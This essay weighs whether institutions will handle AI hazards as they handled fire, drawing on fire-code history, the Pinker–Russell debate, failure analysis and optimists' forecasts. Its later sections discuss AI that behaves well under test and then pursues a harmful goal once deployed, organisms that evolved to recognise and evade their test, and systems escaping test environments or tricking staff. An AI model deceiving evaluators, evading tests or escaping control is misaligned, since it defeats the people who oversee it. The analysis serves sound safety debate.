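In 1905 the NFPA agreed a standard for fire hose couplings. It was very simple, specifying little more than the width of a pipe and the number of threads per inch. But only 287 of about 8,000 American cities and towns had adopted it by 1914, and only 700 by 1924. Some changed their couplings only after they had a major fire. When fire swept through the hills of Oakland, California, in 1991, the hydrants there had three-inch outlets, while visiting engines had the standard two-and-a-half-inch couplings. This mismatch was one of many problems the crews faced. Twenty-five people died in the fire, and Oakland replaced its hydrants afterwards.

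In 2004, a century after the Baltimore fire, Seck and Evans found fully standard hydrants in only 18 of the 48 largest American cities. The danger was smaller than this figure suggests, because about 40 of the cities had standard outlets for ordinary hoses, and many engines carried adaptors. But the standard had taken only about a year to write, and cities still had not finished installing it, which shows that agreeing on a remedy is only part of handling a hazard.

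### Buildings first, people later

The Iroquois Theatre in Chicago opened in November 1903, and its owners called it fireproof. On 30 December a sparking stage light set fire to a curtain during a packed matinee, and 602 people died. World Book's *The Iroquois Theater Fire* (2018) explains that the owners had rushed to open for the holiday season. The theatre had no fire alarms or sprinklers, the smoke vents were nailed shut, and the exit doors opened inwards. Locked metal gates, meant to stop people sneaking into better seats, blocked some of the ways out.

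Smithsonian magazine's *A 1903 Fire at a Chicago Theater Killed 602 People* recounts that the city's deputy building commissioner could not understand how there had been enough fire to do so much damage in a building made mostly of steel, brick and cement. Within days the city closed every theatre for safety improvements. The council then passed stricter rules on exits and fireproofing, and New York and other cities followed.

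Those rules did not save the workers at the Triangle Waist Company, which made blouses on the top three floors of a ten-storey building in New York. A fire there on 25 March 1911 killed 146 people, most of them young women. *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*, from the U.S. Department of Labor, describes workers on the ninth floor crowding against doors that their employers had illegally locked. The fire brigade came quickly, but its ladders were too short to reach the workers.

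People had known about these dangers. Edward Croker, the city's fire chief, had said several times that his department could not effectively fight a fire above the seventh floor. Remedies also existed. ISHN's *100 years after Triangle tragedy, fire danger still looms large* reports that an inventor had patented a heat-activated sprinkler in 1872 and that by 1878 one group of insurers had its own engineers inspecting factories. By 1911 the NFPA had adopted 56 standards.

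Gaines (2011) explains in *Triangle Shirtwaist Fire 100th Anniversary* that insurers and builders had concentrated on protecting property. The designers of the Triangle building meant it to withstand a fire, and it did, but people inside died. This matters for anyone who expects insurers to make a new technology safe, because insurers had worked hard to reduce the losses they paid for, and when a factory worker died, most of the loss fell on her family.

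The deaths caused a public outcry, and New York State set up a commission to investigate factories. It held 59 hearings, and its staff visited 3,385 workplaces. Thirteen of the 17 bills it submitted between 1912 and 1914 became law. By chance, the state capitol had caught fire a few days after the Triangle disaster, which made legislators unusually receptive. Employers later tried to weaken the new laws, and the legislature passed many of their bills, but the governor vetoed all except one.

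The NFPA also changed direction. In June 1913 its leaders set up a Committee on Safety to Life, citing the importance the subject "now occupies in the public mind", according to Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 90.00* (2012). The committee first studied fires that had killed people, then wrote standards for stairways, fire escapes and fire drills. NOAA's *Means of Egress* traces today's Life Safety Code, which federal workplace rules drew on, to that work. The factory commission called it "unfortunate that the occurrence of a catastrophe is often necessary" to awaken people to their responsibilities, in a passage reproduced in Famous Trials' *Testimony of Fire Chief Edward F. Croker*.

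Even then, some people had not learned the lesson. A reader of The Roots of Progress cites the Winecoff Hotel in Atlanta, which advertised itself as "absolutely fireproof" and in 1946 had the deadliest hotel fire in American history.

### How far deaths have fallen

The number of Americans who died in fires before the late 1970s is uncertain. *America Burning* (1973), the report of a national commission, gave a figure of 12,000 a year. A later note reduced it to about 6,200. According to that note, such changes might reflect better data and new methods as well as real improvement.

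Annual U.S. fire deaths fell from about 7,400 in 1977 to 3,005 in 2011, a drop of about 71% per head, according to Schaenman and Sondik in *Downward Trend in U.S. Fire Death Rate Has Reversed*. They credit smoke alarms, stricter sprinkler codes, public education, safer products and the decline in smoking, which had been the leading cause of fire deaths. Some of the drop was therefore a by-product of the campaign against smoking, which targeted a different hazard.

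Deaths have since risen. The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries*, which uses NFPA figures, counts 3,920 civilian deaths in 2024. That is 40% fewer than in 1980 but 37% more than in 2012, the lowest year on record. Population growth explains only part of the increase, since the U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Death and Injury Risk* shows that the death rate per head rose 27% from 2014 to 2023. Schaenman and Sondik say nobody understands the reversal well. They suspect that fire departments have put less effort into prevention, which would be an easy mistake after thirty years of falling deaths.

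Most of the long-term improvement came from having fewer fires. Messerschmidt's *Fire Safety in the United States since 1980* reports that home fires fell by about half between 1980 and 2018, from 734,000 to 363,000. But deaths per thousand reported home fires rose from 7.1 in 1980 to 8.9 in 2024. This may be partly because alarms help people put out small fires that they never report, so the fires that do get reported tend to be worse.

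Messerschmidt, the NFPA's research director, thinks making safety technology compulsory works best. Home fires started by someone playing with fire used to kill more than 400 people a year. A standard for child-resistant lighters took effect in 1994, and by 2018 the number had fallen to about 50. Between 2014 and 2018, there were 12 deaths per thousand fires in homes with neither alarms nor sprinklers, compared with 1.1 in homes with sprinklers and hardwired alarms. Newer buildings are more likely to have both, so their other improvements probably account for some of the difference. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Modern Multifamily Buildings Provide the Most Fire Protection* (2025) finds that apartment buildings built from 2000 onwards are much safer than other housing, and credits self-closing doors and fire-safe materials as well as sprinklers. Codes that apply only to new buildings do little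 to protect people in older housing.

### What each side takes from it

The history of fire codes offers plenty of encouragement to anyone who expects ordinary institutions to handle AI. Fire brigades, insurers, manufacturers and city councils each dealt with the problems they faced, without needing a theory of the worst possible fire. According to International Fire and Safety Journal's *City fires cut in half through decades of improved safety measures*, the journalist Bryan Walsh credits the fall in American fire deaths to steady regulation and small innovations rather than any breakthrough.

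*What Managing the Risks of Fire Can Teach Us*, an anonymous blog post, uses the history of fire to argue that AI safeguards "evolve with use", and that trying to perfect alignment before releasing systems widely would slow innovation and leave society more vulnerable. It recommends having many different AI systems, on the grounds that millions of separate hearths spared people from depending on a single dangerous fire. The history of cities shows the opposite. A crowded wooden city with thousands of hearths had thousands of places where a disastrous fire could start, as the Great Fire of London is said to have started in a baker's shop.

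The physicist Max Tegmark draws the opposite lesson. People "screwed up a lot, and then invented the fire extinguisher", he said in VentureBeat's *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence*, but with nuclear weapons or superhuman AI it would be much better to get things right the first time. Future of Life Institute's *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, from an organisation that Tegmark co-founded, adds synthetic biology to the list. (AI writers also use the fire alarm as a metaphor for a signal that would let people admit they see a danger, which Grace (2021) discusses.)

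Tegmark's side has the stronger argument here. Cities survived their fires and had many to learn from. Chicago burned in 1871 and was still able to improve its theatres in 1903. The history therefore provides very little evidence about a hazard that gives people only one chance. But it doesn't show that AI is such a hazard, so Tegmark needs a separate argument for that.

Crawford takes a middle position. He says that safety is not humanity's default state and that people have always had to achieve it deliberately. But he objects to AI safety researchers who reject any measure that wouldn't be fully robust against the most powerful AI imaginable. He acknowledges their reasons: half-measures can breed false confidence, weaknesses may stay hidden until disaster strikes, and the disaster may be too large to learn from. He still wants "every idea that can provide any increment of security", because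 layers of partial protection made people safer from fire and on the roads.

How much protection the layers give depends on whether they fail independently. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. If one fault causes all the failures, the chance is still one in ten. The Iroquois's asbestos curtain, smoke vents and many exits all failed on the same afternoon, probably in part because the same owners had hurried to finish them all. Crawford's approach also faces a difficulty that firefighters don't, because a human attacker, unlike a fire, would look for gaps in the defences, and a sufficiently capable AI system might too.

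Crawford has elsewhere come closer to the "someone will handle it" argument. In a reply in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*, he called AI safety a real issue but "mostly a job for the technologists and founders" who develop and deploy the technology. His history of fire only partly supports this. Engineers invented the pumps and sprinklers, but insurers paid for UL, and it took a state commission to make factory owners follow stricter rules.

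Several writers think insurers could play the same role for AI. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, start from fire insurance in Philadelphia nearly three centuries ago. They argue that insurers would pay for research, set standards and audit AI companies, because insurers want a new technology to spread, since that gives them a new market, and profit by measuring its risks accurately. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related point about UL, whose backers needed honest assessments of electricity because they bore the cost of accidents.

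The Institute for Law & AI is more doubtful. It argues that legal liability can do only a limited amount about many of the most significant AI risks because of the insurers who would normally price and manage them. Insurers also sometimes charge too little for a risk to win customers. Even a well-run insurer may neglect harms it doesn't pay for, as the Triangle fire showed.

### Grenfell Tower

A mature code doesn't guarantee that people will act on what they know. On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It was the worst residential fire in the United Kingdom since the Second World War, as Gowling WLG's *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2 report published* notes. The fire began in a kitchen and spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels made of thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

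The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that officials and companies had known about the danger for years:

- In 1991 a fire spread up the cladding of Knowsley Heights, a tower near Liverpool.
- In 1999 another cladding fire killed a man at Garnock Court, in Scotland. A parliamentary committee said that nobody should wait for a fire with many deaths before acting, and recommended stricter rules for cladding.
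- In 2001 a test for the government showed panels like Grenfell's burning violently. Officials kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules.
- From 2005 Arconic, which made the Grenfell panels, concealed how dangerous they were when folded into the shape that the builders later used.
- In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, in south London, killed six people. The coroner asked the government in 2013 to clarify its guidance on fire spreading outside buildings, but it had not done so by 2017.

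The inquiry concluded that by 2016 the responsible government department was well aware of the risk. But ministers wanted to cut regulation, and officials delayed or ignored even matters that affected people's lives. England banned combustible cladding on new residential towers in 2018, after the disaster the committee had hoped to prevent.

The Grenfell fire is harder to reconcile with the handling argument than the Triangle fire. By 2017 Britain had fire engineers, testing laboratories, detailed regulations and more than a century of experience. People noticed the hazard, and some wanted to fix it, but those who could have changed the rules or withdrawn the panels had other priorities. More research would not have helped much, because the government already had the test results it needed. One terrible fire in a country with thousands of towers is still a small residual risk, but it was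 this small only because each tower burns separately.

### What made fire possible to learn from

Fire has five features that helped people learn to control it:

1. **It is frequent.** Brigades get constant practice, and investigators can compare many fires.
2. **It is local.** One city can burn while others survive, send help and change their own rules.
3. **It is visible.** Nobody doubts afterwards that a fire took place, and investigators can usually find out how it spread.
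4. **Its mechanism is stable.** Fire always needs fuel, heat and oxygen, so a brick wall works as well now as it did in 1800.
5. **It costs insurers money.** Somebody with funds and expertise loses when buildings burn.

The visibility of a hazard mattered even to the commission that followed the Triangle fire. Its chief lawyer thought industrial disease was a greater menace than fire, and its inspectors found fans for removing poisonous gas and dust in only 41 of the 359 chemical plants they visited. But disease killed workers slowly and separately, and it took a fire to get inspectors into the plants. Grenfell shows that a hazard can surprise people even when its physics hasn't changed. Builders had covered the outside of a concrete tower in combustible material, which made the standard advice to stay in their flats while the brigade contained the fire deadly for residents.

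Nobody has had to fight a pandemic caused by an engineered respiratory virus, although natural outbreaks provide some of the same practice. If the virus spread for several days before causing symptoms, it wouldn't stay local, because travellers could carry it to several continents before the first patient felt ill. Doctors would notice it eventually, but late. Its designer might choose a strain that existing vaccines don't stop, and it would keep mutating, so the mechanism is only partly stable. Clean air and good masks should still work against almost any airborne virus, which makes them the nearest equivalent to brick walls. Insurers would have less reason to pay for prevention than they had with fire, because many business policies exclude epidemics.

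An AI system that behaves well whenever people test it, but pursues a harmful goal once companies have installed it everywhere, does no better. Less serious AI failures happen often and may teach developers something about this kind. But every copy of the system would have the same fault, so the failure might not be local, and the system would hide the fault beforehand. Developers also replace their models frequently, and what they learn from one may not apply to the next. SB 53, California's AI safety law, limits financial penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lawsuits might cost the developer more, but probably far less than the full harm.

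A chatbot that gives bad tax advice is much more like a kitchen fire. It makes mistakes often, usually harms one customer at a time, and leaves a written record that an insurer can read.

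## Do engineers already build safety in without separate study?

Fire codes mostly improved after people had died. But engineers also look for dangers in a design before they build it, and if they routinely do this for every technology, AI may not need a separate field of safety research. Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell debated this point in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). Russell had debated LeCun on Facebook the year before. Both Pinker and Russell admired engineering's safety culture, and each thought it supported his side.

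### Pinker's case

Many stories about dangerous AI involve a machine that pursues one goal regardless of side effects, such as one that gives people tumours to experiment on because it was told to cure cancer, or one that floods a town while controlling the water level behind a dam. Pinker called these stories self-refuting, because engineers don't build even stupid machines that way. A car is built to get from A to B, but its makers also fit brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. He argued that the stories also require designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it. Pinker found this "so self-evidently moronic" that he saw no need to warn engineers against it.

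Pinker then used one of Russell's own remarks against him. Russell had told an interviewer that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down: "They just call it building bridges." Pinker said that, in the same way, AI that avoids idiotic side effects is just AI.

Pinker had made this point more rudely in an email that appears in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He wrote that "even my Cuisinart has a safety guard" and accused Russell and others of imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards, then announcing that it must have safeguards.

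A good record supports this confidence. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, points out that death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century. He expects the same of AI, since companies develop it in small steps, test it before use and keep adjusting it. But he credits the fall in deaths to governments and engineers who learned from statistics on accidents that had already happened, so much of the record consists of failures that society could survive.

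Pinker also thought that needless fear does harm. He said it had kept most countries from building nuclear power stations on the scale that France did, which would have helped with climate change. He also worried that clever people would spend their careers on far-fetched disasters. He argued that if any chance of extinction, however tiny, justifies any expense, then we ought to prepare for the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils". Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea.

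Russell drew a different lesson from nuclear power. He thought the industry paid too little attention to the risks, and that the public turned against it after Chernobyl. He overstated the decline when he said the industry had shrunk by a factor of ten or more, since the world's reactors generate more electricity now than in 1986. The two lessons are compatible. Engineers can study how a reactor might explode without frightening the public, and a safer reactor at Chernobyl would have prevented much of the fear that Pinker complained about.

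### Russell's case

Russell's main reply was that safety culture consists of people naming the ways a design could fail. If a reactor is cooled by molten sodium, for example, somebody has to ask what would happen if the sodium touched the water on the turbine side, which could cause an explosion that ripped open the containment. An engineer who asks this isn't against electricity. Russell thought that AI researchers were designing systems around a fixed objective, that this design had a known failure mode, and that pointing it out was ordinary engineering. He compared people who expected to solve the problem without mentioning it to the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

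That was unfair to Pinker, who said he was all for anticipating failure modes and conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. He objected to the particular examples. He thought flooded towns and forced cancer experiments were so unlike anything engineers would build that they wouldn't help make it safe, especially when people called them "existential".

Russell and Pinker made similar forecasts. Russell did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either find a way to make the technology safe or put strong restrictions on it. He said that both men expected sunny weather but disagreed about "how to make sure that it's sunny." Russell therefore accepted the argument's forecast that people will handle the risk, but rejected its claim that early effort adds little.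 In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), according to TIME, an alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an automatic out-of-office reply.

Russell also mentioned a letter from a former president of the main association of AI researchers. The former president wrote that everyone had thought Russell was "nuts" five years earlier, but that he had been right and the field owed him a debt for making it take the risks seriously. If that is true, some of the default response to AI exists because Russell and others pressed for it, and anyone who counts on engineers to anticipate failures is also counting on people like Russell to keep pressing.

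### A failure analysis of a car's brakes

Engineers have formal methods for identifying failure modes. One of the oldest is failure modes and effects analysis, for which the US military published a procedure in 1949. Engineers list the parts of a design, write down how each could fail and what would follow, and score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the result would be), occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how likely it is to go unnoticed until it does harm). They multiply the three scores to get a rough order of priority.

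Here is a small analysis of a car's hydraulic brakes, with invented but plausible scores:

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brake hose splits | The car loses half its braking | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| The pads wear thin | The car takes longer to stop | 6 | 7 | 2 | 84 |
| The fluid absorbs water and boils on a long descent | The pedal sinks to the floor | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |

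Worn pads are the most common of these faults, but they squeal, so drivers notice. Old brake fluid looks much like new fluid and works normally until it gets very hot. The engineers might therefore tell owners to change the fluid every two years, which lowers the occurrence score to 2. They might also tell garages to test it at every service, which lowers the detection score to 3. The product of the scores would fall from 240 to 60, although the failure would be just as severe if it happened.

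The scores are rankings rather than measurements, so their products can mislead. A fatal fault scored 10, 1 and 6 gets the same total as a nuisance scored 3, 5 and 4, so engineers often deal with every fault of severity 9 or 10 first, whatever its product. The table also treats failures one at a time. To find dangerous combinations, engineers can draw a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works backwards through everything that would have to go wrong.

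All this happens before anyone builds the car, which supports Pinker's view. But the engineers already have a complete list of parts. They know that rubber cracks and that brake fluid absorbs water, and they can trace what each fault does to the rest of the car. Garages also have a century of experience with how often these faults occur.

A similar row for a large language model would be much harder to fill in. Russell told CNN (2023) that developers tweak the connections in a huge network until it is good at predicting the next word, then correct its behaviour with the equivalent of "Good dog!" and "Bad dog!". "How they work, we don't know," he said. Suppose the failure is that the model pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, and the severity is 10 because the model is so capable. One engineer might put the occurrence at 2 and another at 8, with no record to show who is right. If both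 put detection at 9, the product could be anywhere from 180 to 720, which expresses the disagreement between Pinker and Russell in numbers but doesn't resolve it.

It would still be useful. Engineers can analyse the ordinary software around the model, such as the controls on which accounts it can use and who can switch it off. When they can't fill in a cell, they have found something that somebody needs to study.

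Civil engineers can take it for granted that a bridge should stay up because they know how to calculate whether it will, and they learned some of this from bridges that fell. In 1940, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, four months after it opened. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of a much stronger wind, but not for the way a long, slender deck can start to oscillate.

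### What testing can establish

Pinker wanted engineers to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything. Russell replied that they can't reliably test even ordinary software. Intel tried billions of examples on its Pentium chip, he said, and still missed a flaw in its arithmetic. (Russell remembered the flaw as one in multiplication, but it was in division.)

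The Pentium gave a wrong answer to roughly one in nine billion random divisions. Engineers who tried a billion random divisions would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no errors. As a rule of thumb, if N random tests produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Aviation regulators want some kinds of catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate this through test flights alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a single aircraft some 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers therefore test the parts and then calculate how the whole aircraft will behave. They need the same kind of knowledge for this as for the brakes.

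The rule of thumb also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives several examples where they did not. In one, the researcher Charles Ofria was simulating evolving organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his program paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then replication rates rose. Ofria found that every test used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop replicating. These very simple programs evolved to evade the test without anyone designing them to, because it removed every fast replicator except those that happened to slow down during it.

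Russell would prefer proof to testing. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and he thought this would have caught the Pentium flaw. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he described extending the method to physical systems such as air traffic control. Engineers write a very cautious description of how aircraft can move, then prove that the program never lets two of them collide. The proof holds as long as real aircraft stay within the description. But he admitted that nobody may be able to prove much about a program that can rewrite itself. By 2020 he was saying that the task was far harder for advanced AI than for ordinary software, whereas engineers could use Pinker's method straight away.

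### What designers leave out

Pinker repeatedly pointed out that real machines have more than one goal. Russell called this a red herring. A system with several goals has to weigh them against one another, so together they amount to a single ranking of possible futures. The danger comes from whatever the designers left out. Russell gave the example of the colour of the sky, which nobody would think to list as a human value, though plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

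He added that an optimiser will typically push whatever its designers left out to an extreme, because this helps with the things they included. Suppose people care about two goods, a and b, which share ten units of some resource, and their wellbeing is √a + √b. The best split is five units each, which gives about 4.5. A system designed to maximise only a will give it all ten units, and wellbeing will fall to about 3.2, a loss of 29%. Now suppose people need both goods, as they need food and water, so that wellbeing is √(ab). The even split gives 5, but giving everything to a gives zero. The harm from an omission therefore depends on whether people can make up for losing one good by having more of another, and on how much of the resource the system controls. A program that picks songs controls so little that it can leave out nearly everything people value and do little harm.

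Pinker answered that a system that ignored such things wouldn't be intelligent. In *Tech Prophecy*, he writes that the ability to balance conflicting goals isn't an add-on that engineers might forget to install, because "it is intelligence." Russell thought this defined intelligence as behaving the way we would like. It is also hard to reconcile with another of Pinker's arguments, that clever machines needn't want to dominate us because being smart is different from wanting something. If so, a machine could be clever enough to understand exactly what people value and still not try to provide it. Pinker was right that capable systems would get better at working out what people mean, and today's language models are good at it, but understanding what people mean doesn't guarantee that they will act on it.

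Russell challenged Pinker to write down an objective that would be safe to give a superintelligent machine. He proposes building AI that is uncertain about what people want and has to keep learning it from them. He himself pointed out that this could also fail, because it might be easier for a machine to change people's preferences than to satisfy them.

### The comparison with jet engines

LeCun has compared AI with cars and aircraft for years. In the half-joking 2016 post to which Muehlhauser replied, LeCun described a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. He later told TIME that it would have been stupid to build the first transatlantic jet in 1960, put a thousand people in it without any tests and "hope it doesn't blow up." He added that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but that designing a reliable one takes expertise,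 and that airliners needed decades of fine tuning.

The magazine added an editor's note about the trial and error behind aviation's present level of safety. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, is a good example, because competent engineers tested the design and still got it wrong. Before it entered service in 1952, they pressurised a section of the cabin thousands of times, and it held. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing 56 people, because the metal of their cabins had fatigued. The engineers had earlier used their test section for a strength test at much higher pressure, which happened to make it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service.

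LeCun accepts this kind of loss. In a statement included in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today with worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects iterative refinement to make AI safe, and says that getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but "will not wipe out humanity." Like the history of city fires, the history of aviation can't establish that last claim, because a plane crash kills only those on board and some people on the ground.

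Russell makes the opposite point in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He describes an aeroplane that has to work perfectly for ever, "having never been tried or tested before," and says he would not board it unless he was absolutely sure that everyone had done their job. This comparison too assumes something disputed, that developers will have had no chance to test for the relevant faults. If weaker systems show the same faults first, as LeCun expects, developers will have had plenty of opportunities for testing.

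LeCun's choice of 1920 also supports his argument less than it seems to. Nobody could have designed a safe turbojet then, since nobody had designed any turbojet. But A. A. Griffith, an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, was already working on why solids crack. He published his theory in 1921, and engineers now predict how cracks grow in aircraft using methods that developed from it. Jets are also a convenient choice because we already know they turned out well. Comparing AI with asbestos in the same way would lead to a gloomier conclusion.

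LeCun's confidence is also in a kind of AI that he would like people to build. In a talk partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are controllable and safe by design, and contrasts them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he agrees with many safety researchers that today's language models are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak to be a threat. The second judgement has become less convincing as the models have improved. LeCun's support for the handling argument is also qualified, because he doesn't think the leading companies are building AI the right way.

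### Would anyone want an unsafe machine?

Companies have a commercial reason to make AI safe, because the more dangerous a technology is, the less people want to use it. Russell himself made this point to Quanta Magazine in 2015. He said that a household robot with poor values might find the fridge empty and the children hungry, and put the cat in the oven. After one or two such incidents people would stop buying robots, so there was "a huge economic incentive to get it right."

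This incentive covers only the harm that falls on whoever makes the decision. Suppose a company would earn $100 million from a system with a 1% chance of a serious accident, which would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The company's own expected loss is $10 million, so it goes ahead. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $510 million, about five times what the company would earn.

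On these figures the company would accept an accident risk of up to 10%, where its own expected loss equals its earnings. Competition makes this worse. If the company would also lose $400 million of existing business to a rival by holding back, it would accept a risk of up to 50%.

Pinker described the same problem in the fossil fuel industry. Russell had suggested that the industry resembles a machine that has a badly chosen objective and has outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker offered a simpler explanation, that people like energy and "no one has had to pay for the external damage they do." Likewise, people could want what AI offers while no one has to pay for the damage it does to others.

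The clearest cases come from weapons. During the Cold War the United States kept bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air so that it would be ready for a surprise attack, and officials knowingly accepted the risk of accidents. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed in Greenland, scattering plutonium over the ice but causing no nuclear explosion. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which had banned nuclear weapons from its territory but could not enforce the ban or make the bombers safer. The United States eventually came to rely on missiles and submarines instead, so the incentive to be safe did work, but only after several crashes.

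Nuclear weapons are unusual, though, because they exist to kill people, their owners will run large risks to have them, and keeping them ready for use makes accidents more likely. A household robot has none of these features, and its owner would be among the first to suffer if it went wrong. The incentive argument is therefore fairly convincing for consumer products, but much less so for military systems or for companies that believe the first to build a very powerful AI will win everything. It also depends on customers noticing the fault. Customers would notice if a robot cooked their cat, but one that behaved well for ten years while hiding a serious fault would sell well until the fault appeared.

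### Harm before release, and faults that hide

Most product regulation assumes that a product becomes dangerous when people start to use it. A faulty brake line doesn't threaten the public until the car is on the road. Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks many proposals for regulating AI copy this model, in which developers build a system, evaluate it, and then either release it or send it back for more work. He gives two reasons why this won't be enough for advanced AI. Tests can't yet reliably predict how a finished system will behave after release. And a capable system might do serious harm during training or testing, by escaping its test environment through a software flaw or by tricking a member of staff.

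Korzekwa argues that an AI system might not need much intelligence to escape. In 1988 a small program that a student released at MIT copied itself to about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet within a day, even though it couldn't plan. The worm shows that software can spread against its victims' wishes, but its human author meant it to spread. Korzekwa also needs to show that an AI system would try to escape of its own accord, and in 2023 his evidence for this came mostly from theory and from programs exploiting bugs in games. He says that rules like those for product safety may still be a useful part of the answer, especially early on.

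Some AI safety researchers go further and doubt that safety engineering is the right model. An aeroplane has an enormous number of parts, but engineers understand each one, and most of the difficulty lies in managing the complexity. An AI agent may be a fairly simple arrangement of software around a model that nobody understands. These researchers most fear that the model will work against the people running it. If they are right, making AI safe is more like protecting a bank from a dishonest employee than designing a reliable aeroplane.

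Random divisions on the flawed Pentium chip would almost never give a wrong answer, but someone who knew to divide 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 could get one every time. An occurrence score describes how often a fault turns up by chance, so it means very little if something is looking for the fault. A system that can tell when people are testing it also makes the detection score unreliable.

In aviation and nuclear power, companies often have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Engineers have tried to write safety cases for systems that face intelligent opponents, but the method is still experimental. Defenders of the engineering model reply that developers merely lack the skill to write a good safety case for advanced AI, and that safety research is meant to develop that skill. Some researchers think developers could already make a case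 that the risk from a powerful but poorly understood model can be kept between 1% and 5%, mainly by restricting and monitoring what it does, but regulators would never license an airliner with a 1% chance of crashing on each flight.

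## Are AI developers and governments handling AI's hazards as optimists predicted?

Between 2019 and 2025, several people who expected others to handle AI's hazards wrote down their forecasts and reasons. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into the systems of outside organisations. Companies and governments had to respond, and their responses can now be compared with those forecasts.

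### The predictions

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, put the chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people at about 90%, even if longtermists did nothing more about the risk. He called the number extremely rough. It excludes the misuse of AI. It also excludes a slower process, which Shah thought "totally possible", in which people hand over so much of the economy to AI systems that they lose control of the future.

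Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to develop gradually, so that weaker versions of a problem would appear before the worst one. He expected researchers to learn from these early failures instead of patching the symptom and putting the system back to work. He gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research once somebody noticed that AI systems treated some people unfairly. Developers kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

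He also thought developers would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He expected that an AI system would have to deceive people before it could wipe them out, so he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people on a smaller scale.

Nearly all of this depended on AI improving in small steps. Shah put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. Since he put the total risk at only 10%, he can have given such a jump a chance of at most about one in seven, even if gradual development carried no risk. Someone who shared his 70% estimate and his view of how researchers behave, but thought a jump as likely as not, would put the total risk at 35% or more.

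AI Impacts interviewed five relative optimists: Shah, Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Adam Gleave and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bergal (2020) reports in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five seemed to expect progress without sudden jumps, and that Shah, Gleave and Christiano also expected people to fix problems as they arose. Bergal noticed that these mostly technical researchers often gave non-technical reasons for optimism. She thought economists or sociologists might be better at judging whether AI researchers will stop and repair a broken system. She suggested looking for cases where people in technology had corrected faults at the expense of short-term profit.

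Gleave thought AI researchers had become almost obsessed with "producing flashy results" and paid too little attention to making systems reliable. He expected them to neglect safety "until they're facing really strong external or commercial pressures." So he still expected somebody to handle the problem, but only under such pressure.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett made a similar forecast about society as a whole. He thought many stories about AI disaster assumed that people would pay little attention to the danger. In one, published by Marius Hobbhahn the year before, a medical AI system hacks a large computing cluster, and the public forgets such incidents within days, as it forgets an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected that people would react much more strongly to harm from a new technology that nobody understood and that was quickly becoming more powerful. Barnett thought events had since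 proved Schubert right. Britain had held a summit on AI safety, leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and President Biden had issued an executive order, all while AI was still fairly harmless. Barnett gave a 60% to 90% chance that by 2035 American rules would include sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

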